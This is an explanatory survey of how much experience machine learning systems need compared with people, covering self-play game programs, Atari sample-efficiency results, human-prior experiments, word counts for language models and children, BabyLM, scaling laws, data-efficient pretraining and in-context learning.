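### Self-play

In a two-player game, a system can practise against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved through self-play. During a match it searched ahead, using one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from random weights and the rules.

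| System | Game | Result | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016 | About 160,000 human games, then over 30 million games of self-play (2015 version) |
| AlphaZero | Chess and Go | Beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, in 2017, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses | 44 million games of chess, 21 million of Go |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, a team battle game | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in 2019 | About 45,000 years of play |
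| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, a war game | Beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in 2018; a later version ranked above 99.8% of active players | Human games, then up to 200 years of play per agent (2018 version) |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, 15–1 with four draws in 2025 | 163 million games |

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games of Go a day would need 11,500 years to play 21 million games, as AlphaZero did. Someone who played Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years of continuous play. OpenAI Five had more than 13,000 times as much, and could still play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. AlphaStar's figure is much lower, partly because it started by imitating people. The figure also covers only one of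 the many agents that trained against each other, so the whole project used far more play.

### Ataraxos

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and hides their identities from the other. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and a good player has to bluff. This makes self-play unstable, for the same reason it would be in rock-paper-scissors. If a system plays rock too often, its copy learns to play paper, which then makes scissors the best choice, and training can cycle through these strategies without improving the system.

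*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos avoided this. Early in training, a penalty kept its moves close to random while the training procedure made large changes to its weights. The procedure then gradually reduced the penalty and the size of the changes. A separate network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play, where the true answers are available. During a match, Ataraxos used these guesses to fill in the board, played out about a thousand continuations up to 40 turns ahead, and chose a move in 1.26 seconds on average.

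Niemeijer played his 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks and earned extra money for every win or draw. He could study the program's habits between games, but it did not adapt to him. Ataraxos still won 85% of the available points, an unprecedented margin at the top level of human play.

DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash, the predecessor of Ataraxos, had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, according to The Decoder, more than thirty times as many as the stronger Ataraxos. Ataraxos needed fewer games partly because it trained only on moves that seemed to make a large difference to the result. This also cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5.

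Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a similar project, which took seven days on four graphics processors to train a program to play an online war game. The program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The project's simulator can run more than 40 million frames a second on a single processor.

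Superhuman play has therefore become cheap, but mostly because simulated games cost little to run. A person who played ten games of Stratego a day for sixty years would play about 219,000 games, and Ataraxos played over 700 times as many.

### The Frostbite critique

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), is the best-known criticism of these systems as models of human learning. Its main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then reach it before time runs out. Jumping on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and jumping on that floe again adds nothing for a while.

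After 924 hours of playing Frostbite, DQN scored less than 10% of what the professional tester did. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, so the method could eventually learn the game. But one of these versions scored only 19% after 116 hours and under 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the researchers, cognitive scientists who had chosen the game as an example, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the tester's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. They are hardly a representative sample, but an unusual talent for Frostbite could not account for a difference this large.

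Lake and colleagues also argued that people learning a game build a model of what the objects are and what causes what, then use it to plan for whatever goal they have. A person who understands Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a few points, or touch every ice floe exactly once. DQN instead stores values for one goal, the highest score, and would need retraining for each new one.

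A reviewer objected that comparing DQN with people was unfair, because a person has years of experience with related problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues accepted this difference but thought it supported their case. People "never start completely from scratch", so a machine meant to learn like a person should also bring earlier knowledge to a new task. The game-playing programs of 2016 had no such knowledge, unlike the pretrained models that researchers tested on unfamiliar games a decade later.

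### Altered Breakout and strange Go

Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colours or appearance of objects would ruin DQN's play, but did not test this. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious ran a similar test with Breakout. They trained a network with A3C, another reinforcement learning method from DeepMind, until it played the standard game well. When they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, a change a person would hardly notice, the network's average score fell almost to zero. It also did badly when they put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen.

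Vicarious's system handled these changes much better, but it received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, while the network worked from pixels. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the network's narrowness than of the merits of Vicarious's system.

The network may have been narrow because its training was. If the paddle never changes height, nothing in training penalises a network for relying on exact positions. OpenAI tested this in 2019 with 16 games whose levels a program generated at random. Networks trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, but the difference shrank as the number of training levels grew. In some games, it disappeared only after training on as many as 10,000 levels. Varied practice can therefore produce more general skill, but a network needs even more practice to gain it.

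Go provides a harder case, because self-play already generates a great variety of positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's approach. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late to save them.

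Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. A human professional who lost this way would probably see what had gone wrong after one or two games. KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training, but a newly trained opponent still won 91% of its games against the updated program. Programs using two other defences, one of which replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, also lost most of their games against new opponents.

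People have blind spots too, and finding KataGo's took a specially trained program. In ordinary games KataGo remains much stronger than any human. But after millions of practice games, it apparently had not learned a general rule for when a group of stones is safe, which beginners learn within weeks.

### Human scores from two hours of play

The critics' strongest evidence was the amount of practice these systems needed, which researchers have since reduced enormously. The Atari 100k test limits a system to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 1.85 hours of play per game, close to the human tester's two hours. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%.

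In 2021 Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, the first system whose mean score (194%) and median score (109%) on this test both exceeded the human score. DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same 26 games, after 500 times as much play.

EfficientZero learns a model of the game as well as how to play it. One network compresses the screen into a set of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. The system can then try out many sequences of actions in the model before it makes a single move in the real game. DeepMind's MuZero already worked like this, but its median was only 23% when it had just two hours of play. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

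1. They gave the model more to learn from. MuZero trained its model only on rewards and on estimates of how well the game was going, which amount to a few numbers per step, and most rewards are zero. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the real next screen. That supplies hundreds of numbers at every step, even when nobody scores.
2. They stopped asking for exact timing. In Pong it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but hard to tell in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps.
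3. They corrected for old records. A system with little data has to replay moments from when it played badly, and the rewards that followed then are a poor guide to what it could achieve now. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards when a record is older, and works out the rest by searching ahead with its current networks.

The researchers removed one change at a time to measure its effect.

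| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 109% |
| Without the correction for old records | 84% |
| Without predicting total rewards | 55% |
| Without comparing predicted and real states | 34% |
| MuZero | 23% |

EfficientZero's results varied widely from game to game. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it reached 1,432%, and without that game its mean would fall from 194% to about 145%. In six games it covered less than a tenth of the distance from random play to the human score. One of the six was Frostbite, where it scored 296 points and the human scored 4,335, so the critique by Lake and colleagues still applied to the game they had chosen.

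*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents BBF, a system that beat the human score in 12 of the games without planning ahead in a learned model. It uses a larger network and replays past experience much more often. DQN updated its weights once every four actions, while the best-performing version of BBF updated them eight times after every action, 32 times as often. So much repetition encourages overfitting, which BBF counters partly by periodically resetting some of its weights.

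*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the earlier design to tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling simulated robots. Its median on the Atari test was about 129%, and it still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) improved on BBF by averaging the estimates of five networks. Measured by the mean of the middle half of all results, which limits the influence of games like Breakout, the new system scored 96% and BBF 84%, both with less replay than BBF uses at its best. EfficientZero V2 probably still holds the record, but nobody has compared it with the new system under the same conditions.

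Human-level results on this test are still unusual. DreamerV3, a widely used system that also learns a model, has a median of 49%, and the new method in *NASDAQ* (2026) reaches 34%.

These systems use more computing to learn from less practice. Averaging five networks took about eight times as much processor time as BBF alone. The system in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* needs 17 hours on a graphics card to learn from less than two hours of Breakout, and two rival systems need 27 and 75 hours. The two-hour count also leaves out the trial runs that researchers used to choose a design and its settings. For human players, it leaves out everything they knew before they started playing.

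### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much that earlier knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They made other versions that looked different but had the same layout and rules. For example, they replaced the key and the spikes with plain coloured blocks, or filled the empty space with patterns that resembled platforms. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

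| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same patterned space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
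| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players less than knowing that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. When all the cues were hidden, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

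The altered versions might have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system on a smaller game with similar changes. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the system's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks are built on the assumption that they do. These results make visual clutter a less likely explanation, although a pattern that confuses people might not confuse a network.

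Unfamiliar graphics slowed people considerably in this experiment, but they still needed far fewer key presses than the trained system. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the system needed about 4 million in both cases. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with normal graphics and about 600 times as many as they needed with unfamiliar ones. The larger game was too hard for the trained system, but people could finish it in 20 minutes with every object cue hidden.

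The players still knew other things, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. Turning gravity sideways raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. They did not test ordinary players on it, so the experiment can't show how much of the human advantage would remain without any relevant knowledge. It also doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn.

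Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

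## 2020 to 2026: how many words language models and children need

The gap in experience between machines and people is even larger in language than in games. Leading language models train on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears or reads while growing up.

### Counting words

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel's essay of June 2026, assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words in eighteen years, close to his figure of 200 million. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates a similar rate from transcripts of family recordings of 42 children, with adults speaking about 1,537 words an hour to a child. At twelve hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month, 20 million by the third birthday and 121 million by the eighteenth,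 not counting anything the child reads.

Patel estimates that frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the 200 million words Patel assumes a person meets, and 200 trillion is a million times as many. A word is slightly more than one token on average, but the estimates are too rough for that to matter. At the rate Patel assumes, a person would need 900,000 years to meet 10 trillion words.

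The ratio is much smaller if one also counts what a person sees and hears apart from words. Patel guesses that this would bring the person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood.

| A person's experience | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million words | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 billion tokens, including sights and sounds | 1,000 | 20,000 |
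| 200 billion tokens, including sights and sounds | 50 | 1,000 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the first, because there is no natural way to count the tokens in a view of a kitchen. The number depends on how finely one divides the scene and how often one samples it. Patel doubts that the extra tokens matter much. People who are blind or deaf from birth miss a large part of them and still develop the same general intelligence. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that nobody needs all of those sights and sounds, but weaker evidence that people could manage with none of them, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around.

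A more basic problem is that these ratios compare experience but not skill. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no single adult can do. Some of its extra training went into that breadth. To measure learning efficiency properly, researchers have to hold either skill or experience fixed. Several groups have held experience fixed by training small models on about as many words as a child hears.

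### Children speed up as they learn

Frank's study, published in August 2026, compares how quickly children and language models learn individual words. Its data come from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used records of 1,841 children whose parents had filled in the checklist at least three times. The children were between 8 and 36 months old and were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese.

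Earlier researchers pictured each word as a bucket and each hearing of it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops get bigger as the child gets older. The chance that a child says a particular word is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. This is the same σ function that neural networks use. Ability grows with age t, in months:

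θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H

Here ξ is the child's general efficiency at learning words, and H is the constant number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ matters most. If κ is 1, all experience counts equally, and the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to age. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more. The table shows the effect for a word that a typical child has a 10% chance of saying at 18 months.

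| Age in months | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | 10% |
| 21 | 11% | 41% |
| 24 | 13% | 78% |
| 30 | 16% | 98% |

The average exponent κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records, and the fitted model gave 99.5% of children an exponent above 1. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse in every set. It predicted that children learn the listed words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years, although the oldest children in the study were three.

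Word frequencies support the idea that later experience counts for more. Frank combined the age at which half of children say each word with how often adults use it, and found that children needed to hear a word far fewer times if they learned it later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

Frank trained small networks of the GPT-2 type, with 124 million weights, on 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well each network predicted each word during training and fitted the same kind of curve. The exponents clustered around 1, which means that learning did not accelerate. These networks had gone through the text many times, which a child cannot do, so he also trained 180 networks on samples ranging from half a million words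 to the full 24 million, and again found no acceleration. Every doubling of the data removed about 20% of the error that more data could still remove, regardless of how much text the network had been trained on, whereas for children that share increased with age.

The tests differed somewhat, since parents reported whether a child said a word, while the networks had to predict it in a sentence. To check one possible source of bias, Frank applied the networks' curve-fitting method to the children's records, and the resulting exponents were still far above 1.

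Frank's results do not explain why children's learning speeds up. Toddlers' memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and they also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. Age and experience rise together in these records, so the study cannot separate their effects. Frank thinks simpler speech from parents is an unlikely cause, because parents do not adjust their language closely to a child's level and training language models on easy text first has not helped them.

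He also notes that his evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment, and that parents' reports partly measure how much a child talks. Most families filled in the checklist too few times to estimate an individual child's exponent precisely.

The size of the exponent also depends on an assumption about randomness. If a child started to say each word after exactly 500 hearings, the word would appear suddenly and the formula would assign it a high exponent, even though every hearing counted equally. The falling number of hearings is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the exponent, although early and late words also differ in other ways. The study shows that small networks trained in the usual way do not learn words on a child's schedule, even from a child's data. It provides much weaker evidence about large pretrained models, which can often use a new word after seeing it once.

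### The BabyLM contests

In BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words. By the estimates above, a child encounters that many in nine to fifteen years. Another division of the contest allows only 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text that is 29% conversation with children. The rest includes children's books, film subtitles, adult conversation and the Simple English edition of Wikipedia.

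In the early contests, entrants with bigger computers gained an advantage by training on the same text many times. For the third contest, in 2025, the organisers limited total exposure in the 100-million-word division to a billion words, or ten passes over the full allowance. They considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table gives average scores on a set of language tests, with an ordinary GPT-2 network and the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, for comparison.

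| Words allowed | Ordinary GPT-2 | Best version of GPT-BERT | Best 2025 contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 55.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| 10 million | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

The best methods changed the network's design or its training task. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on either side, so it gets more practice from each sentence. The best 2025 entry trained on 10 million words hid the tokens it was worst at predicting. The leading new entry trained on 100 million words scored well below GPT-BERT. It was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after varying amounts of it are removed.

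Both leading systems in the 10-million-word division scored higher than the ordinary GPT-2 trained on 100 million words. On these tests, a better method therefore more than made up for having a tenth of the text. The GPT-2 had only basic tuning, though, and a more carefully tuned one might narrow the difference.

The most popular idea was curriculum learning, presenting easy text before hard text. It was again less effective than changes to the network or the training task. A new division let a larger model act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the student model completed stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. This entry scored 54.4, barely above the organisers' teacher-based system at 54.1 and below an ordinary network trained on text alone. Adding pictures has not helped so far. The only entry in the division with pictures scored 49.0, while the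 organisers' two systems scored about 55.

How close these models come to people depends on the test. One test gives the model pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on trillions. On harder tests, such as whether one sentence implies another, all of them scored below people. Raha Askari and colleagues tested whether such models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary norms of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer, and found that the models did much worse than children.

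The small models also failed to develop robust in-context learning, which works without changing a model's weights. The organisers looked into testing entries with prompts alone, but concluded that the models had too little training text, so they kept adjusting each model's weights for each task. Charpentier and colleagues offer an explanation from a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in which in-context learning seems to depend on "induction heads". These parts of a transformer look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears once in a text, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely after the next "Mrs". Olsson's group found that these heads form only after a network has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A hundred million words are about 130 million tokens, and ten passes bring the total to 1.3 billion, about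 half the lower figure.

The explanation fits the numbers, but the threshold comes from networks trained on other text, and the organisers did not look for induction heads in the entries. If it is right, current models need billions of tokens before they can learn from a handful of examples, whereas two-year-olds already learn some words after hearing them a few times.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) questions how much the BabyLM contests can show about children. Researchers do not agree on what a realistic collection of text for a child would contain, and the usual training methods oversimplify how children learn. These objections apply mainly to BabyLM as a model of childhood. It still works well as a test of how much a network can learn from limited text, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) extends it to more languages.

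### What a bigger model can save

Larger networks learn more from each token, so one might hope that size alone will close the gap. Patel mentions a common version of this argument. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, while he estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, models might need to be only 20 times larger.

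A scaling law gives a way to check this. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. They used it to design a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

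The formula shows how much less text a model of unlimited size would need to reach the same loss as the best possible model for a given computing budget.

1. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller therefore costs nothing extra. It lowers the size term by 0.34% and raises the data term by 0.28%.
2. If the model is already the best for its budget, this exchange cannot improve it, so the two effects must cancel: 0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term. The size term is therefore 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.824 times the data term.
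3. With an infinitely large model, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.824 times its old value without changing the loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1 / D^0.28, so the amount of text can shrink by a factor of 1.824^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. Even an infinitely large model would only reduce the ratio from 50,000 to about 5,900. He concludes that people are on a different learning curve. He rejects the reply that evolution supplied the missing training, because the genome is too small to store the result.

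The figure of 8.5 applies only to a model with the ideal balance of size and data. For other models the formula gives different savings:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Saving with infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate of frontier size, with 100 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 3.3 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 times |
| Ideal balance | any | to match | 8.5 times |
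| A small model trained for cheap everyday use | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 55 times |

Size matters more for the small model because its developer made it smaller than ideal and trained it for longer so that it would take less compute to run. None of these savings is anywhere near 50,000.

The derivation assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than any Hoffmann's group trained, and that the models are trained the same way. The second assumption matters because models trained in other ways learn considerably more from the same text.

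### Getting more from the same text

Most scaling research assumes a plentiful supply of new text, but the largest models are running short of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples. They asked how good a model could become with unlimited computing and 200 million tokens, which happens to be about the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person.

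More passes over the text and larger networks soon stopped helping. After too many passes, the networks began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Larger networks had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula does not include this effect, so it cannot fully describe training on scarce data.

Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger networks were better again, and their loss followed

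L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of weights. The exponent is three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so extra size helped much faster, but the loss would never fall below 3.43.

The second change was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. The average of three 300-million-weight networks beat the limit of 3.43 that the formula set for a single network of any size. One likely reason is that each network learns different useful patterns from the same text. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that with unlimited networks of unlimited size, their method would match the standard one on 5.17 times less data. In practice, one small network trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the improvement.

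The start-up Q Labs turned the problem into a public contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, using as much computing as they like, and try to predict unseen text as well as possible. In March 2026 Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of networks with 18 billion weights in total, whose predictions were averaged, had matched a standard network trained on ten times as much text.

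In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9. Training many networks from random weights is expensive, so they collected many different networks from a few training runs:

1. They repeatedly raised the learning rate and lowered it again. Each time it reached its lowest point, they saved a copy of the network. The high rate then pushed the weights somewhere new, so the next copy was different.
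2. They trained each new copy partly to match the probabilities given by the copy before it. If the right word is "sofa", the earlier copy may also give "couch" a high probability, which tells the new one something that the text alone does not.
3. They used a small amount of separate text to decide how much each copy should count in the final average.

This method produced 128 copies and a 12-fold saving from two runs, with 256 passes over the text in total. Averaging eight separately trained networks gave about a tenfold saving for the same number of passes. Increasing the passes to 960 raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

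On three tests of reading and everyday knowledge, Mandal and colleagues calculate a larger data saving of 16 times, but this estimate is uncertain. Average accuracy rose from 64.4% with the older method to 66.0% with the new one. Accuracy improves so slowly with data that this small difference raised the estimated saving from 12 to 16 times. Each test score has a statistical uncertainty of about one percentage point, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

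Another approach is to give a network useful priors before it reads any real text. Researchers have pretrained networks on strings of correctly nested brackets, or on grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule, in the hope that the networks would learn to track structure over long distances. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that for a fixed amount of computing, no network trained on these exercises first predicted new text better than one that just reread the same 100 million tokens. Extra computing spent on the exercises did help when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. The networks also forgot most of what they had learned from the exercises once they moved on to real text. One improvement that an earlier group had reported disappeared when Stern and colleagues chose better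 random starting weights.

These results show that standard pretraining wastes much of the information in its text. If a saving of 12.9 times held for frontier models, it would reduce a ratio of 50,000 to about 3,900 and a ratio of a million to about 78,000. Multiplying this saving by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula would be wrong, because the Slowrun networks are already very large for the amount of text they get. Kim's group predicts that its savings would persist with more data, but the experiments used at most a few billion different tokens, and frontier models get thousands of times more.

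These methods save data by using more computation. Over 960 passes, the June system processed 96 billion tokens to learn what a standard network learns from about 1.3 billion different ones. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the best possible result from repeated text can take so many training steps, one after another, that it becomes impractical even for a developer with plenty of chips. Children hear most sentences once and do not learn through this kind of repetition.

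### Why inefficient training still pays

A developer needs to train a model only once to serve all of its customers. If, hypothetically, training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each session. Training on a tenth of the text would save part of those 10 cents, which the customer would hardly notice. This is why Patel thinks developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a large profit.

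The argument works best for common tasks. Much of what programmers, analysts and accountants do is routine, so an AI developer can collect examples of it, train a model on them and sell that model to millions of people. The model doesn't have to learn these tasks quickly, because it learns them before customers use it. Patel takes the laboratories' fast-growing revenue as evidence that such models are worth a great deal even if they don't learn as efficiently as humans.

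It works less well for specialised skills, where there are fewer customers to share the cost and little existing text to learn from. Developers have to pay experts to produce the data. Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply it, seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and consultants to draft market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The industry earns billions of dollars a year.

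The model also needs far more practice than a student, who may do a textbook problem once or twice. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, and it has many more tasks to do. Patel compares this to a person who needs decades of courses and hundreds of professors to learn how to format a document. He argues that pretraining does not remove the problem, because an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers and a pretrained model cannot.

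He also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data cheaply by collecting a model's answers, but they cannot see its design or training methods. He reasons that catching up should take longer if design and training methods were the main source of progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, because competitors also read the same published research and hire from the same pool of people.

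The cost of expert data matters most in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, because nobody can collect examples of those in advance. Patel considers software engineering one of these jobs and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the laboratories plan to handle such work by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. He leaves open whether models that lack human learning efficiency can discover how to achieve it.

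## 2019 to 2026: learning a new task on the spot

Developers train a language model slowly, on vast amounts of text, but the finished model can pick up a new task from a few lines. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made this ability widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They tested it without retraining it for each task, by writing a few solved examples into its input and letting it continue the text. GPT-3 got about a third of three-digit additions right with no examples, and about 80% with solved examples.

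### Examples in the input

Given the input "Paris: FRA-5, Lima: PER-4, Cairo:", a good model will continue with "EGY-5". The notation is a country code followed by the number of letters in the city's name, and it probably never appeared in the model's training data.

The model's weights do not change. A transformer computes a long list of numbers for each token, and in every layer those numbers depend partly on the numbers for earlier tokens. The numbers at the final colon, and the prediction of what comes next, therefore depend on the Paris and Lima entries. Deleting those two entries removes the information the model needs to choose the right notation.

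Training on the same entries would change the model's weights. Two examples would probably be too few to teach the notation reliably, but any change would last and affect every later use of the model. In-context learning is immediate and takes little compute, but it lasts only while the text is in the context window, which limits how much a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while some models in 2026 accept a million tokens.

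In the Cairo example, the model had already learned in pretraining that Cairo is in Egypt. The two entries only indicated which of the many things it had learned about Cairo to write down. Some early experiments suggested that in-context learning rarely did more than this. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification tasks fell only slightly. A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the answers in the examples. Small models mostly kept giving their usual answers, but large models began reversing theirs, so the large models were learning something from the examples that contradicted their training.

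Models with longer context windows could learn more from a single prompt. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

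François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, gives no credit for knowledge like the country codes. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already encountered. Suppose two learners master a task equally well after 4 units of practice each, and the task has a difficulty of 12, in invented units. Each learner's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of their prior relevant knowledge and practice. The one who started with 2 units of knowledge scores 12 / 6 = 2, while the one who started with 20 scores 12 / 24 = 0.5.

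Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that could perform a task, and no general procedure can find that program. A practical test instead has to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone.

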